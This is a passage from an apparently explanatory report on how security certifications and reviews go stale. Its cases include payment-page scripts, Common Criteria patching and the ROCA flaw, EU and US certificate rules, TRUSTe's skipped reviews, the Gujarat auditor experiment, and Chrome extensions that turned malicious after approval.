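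The two groups differ, though. In Verizon's 2016 report, 42.6% of the card breaches were at organisations with 11 to 100 employees, far smaller than Fortune 500 companies. Only about 9% of the organisations breached between 2010 and 2015 had validated their compliance beforehand. The rest had no certificate that could have decayed, so their breaches support adopting the standard but provide very little evidence about what happens between assessments. Settling the question would require comparing breached and unbreached companies of similar size, all previously validated, using assessors who didn't know which had been breached.

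### Payment pages that change without the merchant

Online checkout pages often run scripts from other companies, for purposes such as chat, analytics or advertising. When the page loads a script from the supplier's server, any change the supplier makes reaches the next customer, much as with a remote tool for an AI agent. An attacker who can alter the script can copy card numbers as customers type them. In 2018, malicious scripts on an airline's website captured data from 380,000 transactions. In a survey of more than 7,000 merchant websites contributed to Verizon's 2024 report, Source Defense, which sells protection against such attacks, counted 51,968 scripts on payment pages.

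An annual assessor is unlikely to catch a script that changes for only a few weeks between assessments. Since March 31, 2025, the standard has required merchants covered by these rules to keep an inventory of such scripts, justify each one in writing, authorise it and ensure its integrity. They must also run a mechanism that detects unauthorised changes to payment pages. Briel (2026) explains in *Beyond the checkout button* that monitoring doesn't have to be continuous, because the standard prescribes how often the mechanism must run. But merchants must investigate alerts promptly, without waiting for the next assessment.

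Verizon said in 2024 that it was too early to say whether the new version would help companies keep their controls in place. Detecting changes also takes ongoing work, and in 2023, 13.8% of companies did not fully meet the older control that required it.

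## Common Criteria certificates for product versions

A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration, whereas SOC 2 reports and payment-card assessments describe how a company works. Common Criteria is an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating the security of firewalls, operating systems, smart-card chips and similar products. It has been in use since about 2000, mostly because governments ask for it when they buy such products. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) counts 5,394 certified products up to November 2023, about a third of them smart cards and their chips.

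### From security target to certificate

The vendor defines the target of evaluation, which is the part of the product that the laboratory will examine and the certificate will cover, along with the permitted settings. It then writes a security target, which sets out the threats the product should withstand, the security functions that counter them, and any assumptions about where customers will use it. The functions come from a standard catalogue. One entry requires a product to link each event in its log to the user who caused it. For common types of product, the vendor can adopt a ready-made list called a protection profile, which helps buyers compare products.

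An accredited laboratory checks the product against the security target. How thoroughly it does so depends on the evaluation assurance level, which runs from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level requires more evidence from the developer and more testing, but no extra security functions. Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier point out in *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice* (2014) that the level therefore doesn't show whether the software is secure. A national certification body, such as Germany's BSI or France's ANSSI, issues the certificate based on the laboratory's findings, and other countries in a recognition arrangement accept it.

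Because the vendor draws the boundary, it can leave out the part a buyer would worry about most. *sec-certs* gives the example of a network camera whose evaluation assumed that no attacker could connect a device to its local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the network connection, the obvious way to attack such a camera.

An EAL4 evaluation can take one to two years, according to Kaluvuri and colleagues, and *sec-certs* puts the cost of certification at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

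### The patch dilemma

Suppose a ministry is allowed to use only certified firewalls, and a vendor gets version 4.1 of its firewall certified in March. In June a researcher discovers a flaw that lets outsiders in, and within a week the vendor releases version 4.2 to fix it. The ministry must now choose between version 4.1, which is certified but has a known flaw, and version 4.2, which fixes the flaw but isn't certified. The vendor has to choose which of the two to sell.

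The official process for certifying a changed version of a product is called assurance continuity. The vendor writes an impact analysis report explaining what it changed and how the change affects security. If the change counts as minor, the certification body can extend the certificate to the new version through a maintenance report, mostly by reviewing documents. If it counts as major, a laboratory has to re-evaluate the product, although it can reuse some of the earlier results. Security patches are hard to classify because a fix may change only one line of code, but that line may be in the function that the certificate covers.

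Few vendors used this procedure in 2014. Kaluvuri and colleagues found that 22% of certified products were under maintenance, or about 15% excluding chips and smart cards. Among databases certified at EAL4 or slightly above, they found publicly known flaws in 85% of those without maintenance and 25% of those with it. The difference is suggestive, but there were few such databases, and vendors that pay for maintenance may also be more careful in other ways. Some of the flaws may also have been outside the certified configuration.

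The *sec-certs* team, based at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, read 25 maintenance updates for products in which somebody had found a flaw after certification. One vendor left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that customers would keep it switched off. Several others argued that the flaw was outside the target of evaluation and so did not affect the certificate. They may have been right, but their reasons are in the impact analysis reports, which are confidential.

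Janovsky and colleagues also found vendors that responded to a flaw by narrowing the certificate's scope instead of fixing the product and having it certified again. This may be the only honest option for a component that nobody can update, such as a chip already inside a card. In other cases, the new certificate is accurate because it no longer covers the flawed part, which the customer still has installed.

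### How many certified products have known flaws

To measure this, the *sec-certs* team matched certificates with the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws. The database identifies affected products by vendor, product name and version. The team's program accepted a match if the vendor was identical, the main version numbers agreed and the names were similar enough. Two researchers checked its matches for 100 certificates and judged 89% of the matches correct.

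The program found at least one flaw for 88 of 1,631 active certificates (5.4%) and 274 of 3,725 archived ones (7.4%). These shares are probably too low, because the program could link a product to a flaw only if it found a record for the product, and it found records for only 684 certificates. Of those 684, 53% had a flaw. That share is probably too high for certified products in general, because the database uses these records to describe vulnerable products, so a product with no known flaw is less likely to have a record. Smart cards hardly appear, since their makers seldom report flaws to this database, and the team left them out of the rest of its analysis.

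About 41% of the flaws were already public before the certification date. Some of the affected certificates may still have been accurate when issued, since the vendor could have patched the product before the evaluation without changing its version number. The certification documents don't list such patches. The other 59% became public later, so a laboratory could not have looked them up in the database, though it might have found some of them itself.

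Certification bodies don't seem to end certificates early because of known flaws. The team found 43 certificates that lasted less than a year, and only two of the certified products had a flaw in the database. The reasons for ending a certificate are usually not public, so a customer can't tell a dangerous product from one that the vendor stopped selling.

Products with higher assurance levels tended to have milder known flaws, but not fewer of them. Assurance level had almost no correlation with the number of known flaws (−0.02) and a modest negative correlation with their average severity (−0.28). Particular requirements, such as stricter vulnerability testing, correlated slightly more strongly with severity (up to −0.35).

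Strict evaluation may catch the worst mistakes, but vendors may also seek high levels for products that are simpler or that outside researchers rarely get to examine. The study can't distinguish these explanations. It also can't separate flaws in the certified part of a product from flaws elsewhere, because the security targets describe the boundary in prose that a program can't reliably interpret. The team counted every flaw as in scope, reasoning that most users expect a certificate to cover the whole product.

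### ROCA

The ROCA flaw made certificates misleading although nobody had changed the products. A smart card's chip creates a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, with which the owner signs documents or proves their identity. In 2017, researchers showed that a software library in chips made by Infineon, a German company, created keys with a hidden regularity. This made it practical to calculate the private key from the public one and then sign in the owner's name. Two of the researchers, Petr Svenda and Vashek Matyas, later worked on *sec-certs*. In March 2026, they presented slides that put the number of affected devices at over a billion.

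The BSI certified Infineon's M7892, one of the affected chips, in 2012 with the faulty library. Other companies then built products on it, including CardOS V5.0 and V5.3, which are card systems for electronic signatures. The BSI certified V5.0 in 2013 and V5.3 in 2014, and both certificates referred to the M7892's certificates.

Products built in layers like this usually undergo composite evaluation. A laboratory normally evaluates the chip first and then the software that runs on it. The company that adds the software has to show that it uses the chip as the chip's certificate requires, but doesn't have to prove again that the chip is secure. This saves a lot of money and usually makes sense, but it also gave later examiners little reason to look at how the M7892 created its keys.

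On June 20, 2017, an Austrian e-health provider that used the cards sent a warning to all EU member states. It mentioned a weakness in a cryptographic library and named the two CardOS products and the company that had assembled the card platform, but not Infineon. Estonia's national identity cards used the same library on a different Infineon chip, so nothing in the warning indicated that they were affected. The Estonian government learned of the problem only at the beginning of September, shortly before municipal elections in which citizens could use these cards to vote online.

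The certificates wouldn't have been much help to Estonia either. The *sec-certs* team later followed the references from the two CardOS certificates to the M7892, and then to every certificate that referred to the M7892. They found more than a hundred, but Estonia's was not among them. To find it, they had to know that the fault was in the library and start again from every chip that contained the faulty version.

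Even after the flaw became public, it was hard to tell which certified products had it. The entry in the vulnerability database gave the exact version of the library but at first listed mostly laptops and left out smart cards. Searching the official Common Criteria website for the version number turns up 32 certificates. The team's program linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to those. Some of the 119 products were probably safe. A certificate can refer to another merely because it replaces that one, and a card with an affected chip might not use the chip to create keys.

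The M7892's certificate was five years old by then, and the certified chip and its library had not changed since 2012. An inspector who compared a card in use with the certified version would have found no difference.

Perhaps the laboratory should have noticed the flaw, since affected chips can be recognised from statistical patterns in their public keys, and a laboratory could have collected plenty of those keys in 2012. But a pattern is much easier to find when you know it exists. Laboratories also keep their tests confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether this one was careless. Either way, re-verification that only checks whether a product has changed would have missed ROCA every time. Somebody also has to follow new research and know which products contain the affected part.

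### How certified products rely on one another

Janovsky and colleagues wanted to know whether ROCA was an isolated case. They collected 2,712 references between certificates, labelled 400 by hand, and trained a program to classify the rest as pointing either to a component or to an earlier version of the same product. About 62% of smart cards relied on at least one other certified product, compared with fewer than 3% of products outside smart cards and related devices.

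A few components support a large share of the smart cards. Infineon's M7794, another ROCA-affected chip, was the most relied-on, and 77 other products used it directly or indirectly. In November 2023, the ten most important components supported 23% of all smart cards with a valid certificate. The *sec-certs* slides, which use a newer set of 5,780 products, give a figure of 16%. Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the analysis of references among Common Criteria certified products*, again found that about a dozen components support at least a tenth of the whole market.

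The 2024 study also estimated how far a serious flaw would spread. In groups of connected products, about 70% of the products that referred to the most relied-on component used all of it. A flaw in that component would probably affect most of them, so incidents like ROCA are likely to recur. Widely used components also tended to have higher assurance levels, which is somewhat reassuring, but ROCA got through despite such scrutiny.

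To limit the danger, Germany and the Netherlands require a re-evaluation of the oldest certificate in such a stack every 18 months. Judging by the dates on the certificates, about 1% of Dutch products and 23% of German ones broke this rule, though some re-evaluations may never have been made public. In eight cases, certification bodies approved versions of the KoCoBox MED+ device that used a smart-card system whose certificate had already been archived. The latest approval came almost three years after the archiving. After a certificate is archived, valid certificates continue to rely on it for more than a year on average.

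The usual advice for a flaw in a shared software package is to update it everywhere, but this is hard with certified products because any significant update requires another formal evaluation. If Infineon fixes its chip, the maker of the card system needs a new evaluation for the combination, and then so does the company that adds the signature program. The patch dilemma recurs at each layer, and AI agents that rely on tools that rely on other services have similar chains of dependencies.

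### More known flaws since AI joined the search

ROCA took five years to come to light, but many flaws now surface much sooner. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that public records listed more than 100,000 new software vulnerabilities for the year by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. These figures cover all software, with no separate count for certified products.

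The increase matters for certificates because evaluations still take about as long as before. Suppose flaws in a product become public at random times, averaging one a year, and an evaluation takes a year. The version under evaluation then has about a 37% chance of still having no known flaw when the certificate is issued. If the rate doubles to two flaws a year, the chance drops to about 14%. At that rate, most such certificates would be out of date on the day of issue, even though neither the vendor nor the laboratory had done anything wrong.

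According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit about 1.4% of these flaws, much the same share as before, so most flaws don't need an emergency patch. But the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled along with the total, since 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400, while the same share of the 2025 total would be fewer than 700. Vendors also can't be sure in advance which flaws attackers will choose.

### Repairs in the European scheme

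The European Union has written some remedies into law in the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2024/482, which sets the rules for EUCC, the EU's own version of Common Criteria. EUCC took effect in February 2025, according to QIMA's *Common Criteria in 2026*. Its certificates have two levels, "substantial" and "high".

Under the regulation, a certificate lasts at most five years unless a national authority approves a longer period. During that time, the vendor must track newly discovered vulnerabilities, analyse whether they affect the certified product and report to the certification body if they do. If the vendor doesn't deal with a problem, the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate. The vendor therefore has a duty to look for new vulnerabilities in products already certified, a duty that was missing in the ROCA case. It would help less with the Estonian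 part of that case, where the difficulty was finding out who else used the faulty library.

The regulation also addresses the patch dilemma by letting a vendor ask the laboratory to evaluate its process for producing patches along with the product. If somebody later finds a critical vulnerability, the vendor can immediately release a fix made by that process while the laboratory re-evaluates the product. In the firewall example, the ministry could install version 4.2 in June. It would run code that no laboratory had checked yet, but that is better than running a firewall with a known vulnerability. A major change that fixes a less serious flaw still has to go through the ordinary procedure.

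The scheme is less than two years old, so it is too early to judge how well this works. A five-year certificate issued on the scheme's first day would be valid until early 2030. The useful figures will be how often certification bodies suspend certificates and how long vendors take to fix a reported flaw and have the fix re-evaluated.

### American certificates that lapse by date

The United States and Canada jointly run a narrower scheme for cryptographic modules, the software libraries and devices that encrypt data and create keys. The standard is FIPS 140, and the American partner is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). As with Common Criteria, independent laboratories test a particular version of a module. They test it in particular operating environments, so the same module running on a different system is outside the tested configuration.

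These certificates have an end date. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), an online register that NIST keeps up to date, lists November 12, 2031 as the end date for a module used by programs written in Go. Certificates under the older version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, all had the same final deadline. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* announced that any still active on September 21, 2026 would move to a "historical list", and Ivezic (2026), in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*, reported the move the same day.

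The modules kept working, and government agencies may keep them in existing systems. For new purchases, NIST's guidance is that agencies "should not include" them, as Allison explains in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*. The deadline was easy to apply and hard to argue with, but it did not depend on the quality of individual modules, so it removed sound ones along with weak ones.

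NIST can also react to new knowledge in this way. When it retires an encryption method it no longer trusts, it can set a date on which modules that offer the method as approved move to the historical list. It doesn't need to re-examine them, because each certificate lists the module's approved methods. In 2017, Europe had no comparable list of the products that contained Infineon's library. A list of methods wouldn't have been enough to identify the products affected by ROCA, though, because the method was sound and the only fault was in how Infineon's library created the keys.

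Replacement certificates are slow to arrive. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added protection against future quantum computers in April 2025. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, reports that the matching FIPS certificate followed in November 2026, about 19 months later. By December, only 23 of the 854 certificate records under the new standard covered either of the two main quantum-resistant methods. Much of the delay can be time spent waiting for review. The sec-certs *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel module records at least 341 days in the validation process, 250 of them before the review began.

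## TRUSTe privacy seals and the certifier's incentives

A certification scheme can promise regular re-verification but not carry it out. TRUSTe, an American company that sold privacy seals to websites, said it re-examined every client each year. In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a settlement over its allegation that TRUSTe had skipped more than a thousand of these annual reviews.

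TRUSTe started in 1997 as a non-profit and became a for-profit company in July 2008. A website that met its requirements could display a seal. Clicking the seal opened a page on TRUSTe's site that listed the website's name, the seals it held and a validity date for each. The FTC's *Complaint* says the annual review was supposed to catch changes to a privacy policy, such as new tracking for advertisers, and changes of owner or business model, all of which are ordinary for a website.

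### The missing reviews

The FTC alleged that from 2006 until January 2013 TRUSTe skipped the annual review over 1,000 times, while its published requirements said that clients were reviewed every year. TRUSTe (2014) replied that the missed reviews all involved clients with multi-year agreements and made up less than 10% of those scheduled. Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC* (2014) quotes TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, as saying that over 90% of these clients had two-year contracts and were reviewed at renewal, which would mean that most were checked every other year.

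By this account, TRUSTe did its reviews when a contract was up for renewal and missed them in other years. TRUSTe called this a faulty process. That may be all it was, but a company is likely to notice a fault sooner when it loses the company money than when it saves the company work.

The FTC did not say how many of the unreviewed websites had changed their practices, so most of the seals may still have been accurate. On the FTC's account, the false claim was that somebody had checked. In its case against another seal company, ControlScan, the FTC alleged that the company had barely checked websites before giving them seals, according to Dark Reading's *FTC alleges that ControlScan offered 'little or no verification'*. Those seals would have been unreliable from the first day.

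A second charge casts doubt on the reviews that TRUSTe did carry out. Until it became a for-profit company in 2008, TRUSTe required clients to state in their privacy policies, in wording it supplied, that it was a non-profit. Some policies still included the statement in the autumn of 2013, and TRUSTe had recertified clients in the meantime without making them correct it.

TRUSTe paid $200,000 and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The payment came to less than $200 per missed review, while TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year for a website seal. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which runs until at least March 2035, forbids TRUSTe from misstating how or how often it reviews clients. It does not require TRUSTe to review every client annually, so the company could also comply by no longer promising annual reviews.

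### Were certified websites safer?

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared TRUSTe's client list with test results from the company SiteAdvisor for about half a million of the most visited websites. SiteAdvisor's software visited sites automatically, entered a fresh email address into each form it found, and counted the messages that came back. It also installed the programs that a site offered, each on a separate virtual computer, and scanned for spyware. Edelman counted a site as untrustworthy if it failed these or similar tests.

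| | TRUSTe seal | No TRUSTe seal |
|---|---|---|
| Passed SiteAdvisor's tests | 874 | 515,309 |
| Failed | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share that failed | 5.4% | 2.5% |

Websites with the seal were more than twice as likely to fail as those without it. The gap remained when Edelman accounted for the sites' popularity and whether they were commercial.

A seal should make a visitor trust a site more only if good sites hold it more often than bad ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of the good sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of the bad ones. A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

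Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which the worst candidates are the most eager to apply. A famous shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it. An unknown shop that sells its customers' addresses gains a lot, because the seal reassures people who would otherwise stay away. The unknown shop therefore has the stronger reason to buy a seal, unless the certifier's check would keep it out.

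Edelman suggests that visitors may keep trusting the seal because some learn slowly, and because TRUSTe's respectable early members gave it a good name that later members exploited. None of the 28 members in January 1998 failed his tests, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. However, he judged past members by their conduct at the time of his study. A site that was honest in 1999 and went bad in 2003 counts as bad throughout, so the trend doesn't show whether TRUSTe admitted sites carelessly or its members got worse after joining.

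The main objection to the study is that SiteAdvisor didn't test what TRUSTe certified. Edelman gave an email address to one certified site, Maxmoolah.com, which offered "free" gifts, and the address received 485 messages a week. But the site's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, and TRUSTe's rules mostly required a site to disclose what it did with data, so the site may well have deserved its seal under those rules. Edelman answers that visitors take a seal as a general sign of good conduct. That is probably true, but in that case the problem is that the seal's scope was narrow and few visitors understood it.

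TRUSTe made a similar objection, saying that SiteAdvisor might be a useful monitoring tool but was not an authority on privacy. It added that two of the four sites Edelman had named were no longer in its programme and that a third was on its customer list because of a database error. The database error is a weak defence because visitors had no better list to consult.

Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Sites with forms and downloads have more ways to fail such tests, but he still found a gap when he compared only those sites.

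A rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better, with 3 failures among 287 sites. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which had its own conditions. But the numbers are small. Even if BBBOnLine's members had been no better than other websites, there would have been about a 7% chance of three or fewer failures, and Edelman's estimate for complex sites alone suggests members were worse. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and later stopped accepting new ones, apparently because so few sites had chosen to join.

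### Who pays the certifier

TRUSTe's members paid for their own certificates, as companies do for SOC 2 reports and Common Criteria evaluations. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* points out that such a certifier earns a fee for each certificate it issues and nothing for rejecting an applicant. Revoking a certificate also loses it the renewal fees. TRUSTe revoked two certificates in its first ten years. It concluded that none of the 3,416 user complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

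Careful checking takes staff time, but the public sees the same seal whether the check took a week or an hour. A certifier that checks less saves money at once and may lose nothing for years. If it checks more, applicants who expect to fail go to a competitor, as do some who would pass but are in a hurry. SOC 2 auditors, who also compete on speed, face the same pressure.

Fear of losing its reputation can keep a certifier careful if customers find out when it has done a bad job, but somebody who gets spam can rarely tell which website passed on their address. TRUSTe's terms also prohibited users from relying on its certifications, so a visitor let down by a certified site had little chance of compensation.

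None of this requires dishonesty. In *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets* (Kleinman Center for Energy Policy), Cynthia Giles, a former US environmental enforcement chief, and the law professor Cary Coglianese describe laboratory experiments in which auditors were told to imagine that they worked for one side of an invented deal. That was enough to tilt their judgement towards that side.

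Giles and Coglianese also examined 95 carbon-offset projects with serious overclaiming and found that about two thirds of the current auditors at Verra, the largest registry, had audited at least one. Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* objects that they picked known failures out of 2,485 projects. The objection has force, because an auditor who had worked on 30 projects chosen at random would have about a 69% chance of having audited at least one of the 95. The finding is evidence against blaming one or two bad firms, but it can't show how often auditors fail.

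### The Gujarat experiment

Better evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half the plants, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the others, the team made four changes:

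1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (roughly $900) from a common pool.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings had matched these back-checks more closely earned more.

Under the old system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements. They reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, with most readings just below it, but the back-checks found 59% of plants above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

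The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly for the plants in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting better people.

The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network J-PAL. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because mainly the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. The regulator mostly kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so these plants risked the most.

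Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered by itself. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effect could fade after two years, for example if auditors and back-checkers began to collude.

### What could carry over to software

An app store or a directory of AI tools could assign reviewers at random, because it decides what it lists. An accountants' institute would find this harder, because a software company that dislikes its assigned examiner may be able to choose another scheme or do without a certificate. Factories in Gujarat couldn't legally avoid their audits. Examiners also need time to learn a complicated product, and for such cases Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year.

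The certified company might still pay, provided that it can't choose the certifier or negotiate the fee. Gujarat adopted a version of this in 2015, in which software assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed fee. The experiment did not test that arrangement, because it paid auditors from a pool of money raised for the study. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since made random assignment a national rule, but left the fees to guidelines. A single flat fee would suit software badly, because an operating system takes far longer to examine than a calendar tool. Insurers that sponsor certificates for AI agents might also pay.

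Back-checks should work better for some software than for factories. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, but a saved copy of a program stays the same, so a second laboratory that runs the same test should get the same result. A remote tool is more like a factory because it can change between tests. Ten days after the first review, the calendar company would already have shipped at least one update, so the second reviewer would be testing a different program unless somebody had kept the old version.

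Back-checks also need a specific requirement, because two honest reviewers may disagree about whether a vague one was met. Carbon auditors face an extreme version of this problem, because nobody can observe whether a forest would have survived without the project.

Checking whether a review took place requires no such judgement. If TRUSTe had missed 8% of its annual reviews, an outsider who checked 20 client files at random would have had an 81% chance of finding at least one missed review. That check would have taken little work, and the problem it could have exposed lasted seven years.

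*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes related safeguards for audits of leading AI companies. These include standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The paper also warns that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks. The Gujarat reforms made auditors more honest, but they still visited each plant only three times a year. A reviewer who examined all 52 updates the calendar tool receives each year would do about 17 times as many checks.

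## Browser extensions that change after review

Google already reviews every new version of a Chrome extension, so checking all 52 of the calendar tool's yearly updates may be feasible. An extension is a small program that adds a feature to a web browser, such as an ad blocker or a password manager. *Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, 2026) reports that the Chrome Web Store offered nearly 200,000 extensions in December 2025. Many can read and alter every page the user opens, including their bank's login page, so a harmful update can do a lot of damage.

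### How an extension gets into the browser

The developer uploads the code with a manifest, a file that lists the permissions the extension requests. According to Google's *Chrome Web Store review process*, every submission goes through the same review system, no matter how long the developer has been active, and most get a decision within a few days. Google's *Check on your review status* confirms that new versions are reviewed too. Software checks every submission, and people check some, especially those that request sensitive permissions.

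Reviewers may look more closely at new developers, new extensions, dangerous permissions and significant code changes. A small update to an old extension from an established developer fits none of these categories. Spending little time on such updates is reasonable because most are harmless, but a patient attacker would choose this kind of update to avoid close review.

After an update is approved, Chrome installs it automatically. Chrome normally asks for the user's consent only if the update requires more powerful permissions, so an extension that could read every page from the start never has to request that access again.

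Google also sometimes re-examines published extensions, such as after user complaints. If it finds a minor violation, the developer typically has 7 to 30 days to fix it. For a more serious violation, Google removes the extension from the store at once, but people who already have it keep it and get no notice until Chrome disables it several weeks later. Chrome disables an extension on every device, with no way to switch it back on, only in extreme cases such as malware.

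Since 2022 some extensions have also carried badges. For the Featured badge, Google says its staff "manually evaluate each extension before it receives the badge," as quoted in BetaNews' *Google is making it easier to find the best browser extensions* (2022). The Established Publisher badge goes to developers who have proved their identity and built a good record with Google, according to Google's *Find great extensions with new Chrome Web Store badges*. Developers can't buy either badge, but a badge may move an extension up the search results.

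How an extension loses the Featured badge is much less clear. In *Announcement*, Vincent (2022) told developers on Google's behalf that the company had intentionally avoided words like "rules" and "requirements" for its criteria. Google seems to have made no public commitment to repeat the manual evaluation for new versions. The badge stays on the listing as versions change, even though the evaluation covers only one of them.

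### ShadyPanda

In December 2025, Koi Security, a company that sells protection against harmful extensions, published a report on a group it calls ShadyPanda. Five of the extensions it describes, including Clean Master, had worked normally since 2018, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users*. Hackread's *7 Year Long ShadyPanda Attack Spied on 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* reports that Clean Master had gained Featured and Verified status.

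In mid-2024 the group sent out an update that made the five extensions contact its server every hour and run whatever code they received. That code recorded the websites people visited and sent their browsing histories away. About 300,000 users had one of the five. The extensions had been clean for roughly six years before the update, and Koi's report exposed them almost a year and a half after it.

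According to Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025), the extensions were also hard to detect because they behaved harmlessly when someone opened the browser's developer tools, where a researcher would look for odd behaviour. The review of the mid-2024 version was nearly the only chance to catch them, because earlier versions contained nothing harmful and afterwards the harmful instructions were on a server that the store doesn't review.

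Most of the coverage treats the years before the spying began as part of a plan. It may have been, or the developers may have started out honestly and later found that spying paid better. A reviewer in 2018 would have seen the same clean code in either case.

The headline figure of 4.3 million covers the whole campaign, and more than nine tenths of it comes from a different operation. In 2023 the publisher of Clean Master on Microsoft's Edge browser added five more extensions to the Edge store, which together reached over 4 million installs. ThaiCERT's *Warning for Chrome and Edge Users* (2025) reports that one of them, WeTab, had 3 million. It is less clear that these extensions were clean when Microsoft approved them, so some of the approvals may have been wrong from the start.

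Install counts don't measure how many people were affected. Google's support staff told Hsu, Tran and Fass that the user count in Chrome's store is the number of browsers with the extension that checked in during the past week (*What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, 2024). The count therefore includes someone with two computers twice and leaves out anyone who removed the extension last month. Publishers who want to look popular also have a reason to fake installs.

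In response to the report, a Google spokesperson confirmed that none of the listed extensions were live in the company's store, and Microsoft said it had removed all those identified as malicious from its own, according to CyberGuy's *Malicious browser extensions hit 4.3M users*. Neither statement explains how the update passed review. Google's statement also covers only its store, while Koi's Tuval Admoni warned that infected browsers still contained the means for further attacks. If Google classed the extensions as malware, its own procedure should have disabled them in those browsers too.

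### RedDirection and the value of a badge

Koi had described a similar campaign in July 2025, which it named RedDirection. It began with a colour picker for Chrome that had over 100,000 installs, more than 800 reviews, a verified badge and a featured place in the store. The tool worked as advertised and had been legitimate for years. After an update, it also sent the address of every page the user visited to a remote server, which could redirect the browser elsewhere.

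Koi Security linked 18 extensions to the campaign, 10 for Chrome and 8 for Edge, by following the servers and similar code. Together they had 2.3 million users. Koi found that their code had been clean, in some cases for years, before updates introduced the malware. The surveillance is well documented because Koi published some of the code that did it. It is less certain what the attackers did with the redirects. Koi's examples of the danger, a fake bank page and a fake software download, are hypothetical, and it names no victim.

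When Koi found the colour picker, it still had the badge that an earlier version had earned. In *Chrome Web Store updates* (Bay, 2026), Google announced that it would end the Featured badge later in 2026, saying that higher standards across the store had made the badge less meaningful. Google now encourages people to treat user ratings as the strongest sign of quality, and is changing the ratings to give more weight to recent reviews.

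Recent reviews are a better guide to an extension's current version than old ones, but only if users notice that something is wrong. Hsu and colleagues found that users mostly don't. Among extensions with ratings, the median was 5 out of 5 for those with no known problem and 4.997 for malware. About half of the malware had no ratings. A colour picker that spies on its users can still work properly, so they have no obvious reason to complain.

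### Three ways to send a bad update

ShadyPanda's five extensions seem to be the work of a patient author who owned them throughout. An attacker can also buy an extension that someone else built or break into its developer's account.

Buying a browser extension is fairly easy. Chipp.in, a technology blog, puts the price of a popular one at five or even six figures, depending mostly on the number of users. Van Damme (2022) explained on Google's developer forum that a transferred Chrome extension keeps its ID, users, reviews and ratings. Its users keep receiving updates and, according to Chipp.in, no browser tells them that the owner has changed.

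A developer put the extension QuickLens up for sale in October 2025, two days after publishing it, according to Briefly's *Chrome Extension Turns Malicious After Ownership Transfer*. Its listed owner changed on February 1, 2026. By March, QuickLens and ShotBird, another extension originally from the same developer, had both turned malicious after what The Hacker News (2026) describes as an apparent transfer of ownership. ShotBird had received a Featured flag in January 2025, before the transfer, according to Chofield's *Chrome extensions turned malicious after ownership transfer*. The two extensions had about 7,800 users combined.

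The result was milder for Dark Mode Google Docs, a larger extension with about 500,000 installs, which added pop-up advertising and tracking shortly after it was sold. In *Dark Mode Google Docs Added Advertising After an Ownership Change*, Mosajjal found the additions by comparing two consecutive versions, but did not establish any theft of passwords. Many buyers probably want this sort of income, and store rules may allow some of it, but the users still ended up with a different product from the one they chose.

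The best-known break-in happened in December 2024 at Cyberhaven, a data-security company whose extension had about 400,000 users. Attackers tricked an employee into giving them access to the extension and published a harmful version of it in the company's name. Cyberhaven noticed and withdrew it within about a day. There were other victims, and *A Study on Malicious Browser Extensions in 2025* cites a BleepingComputer report on 35 hijacked Chrome extensions.

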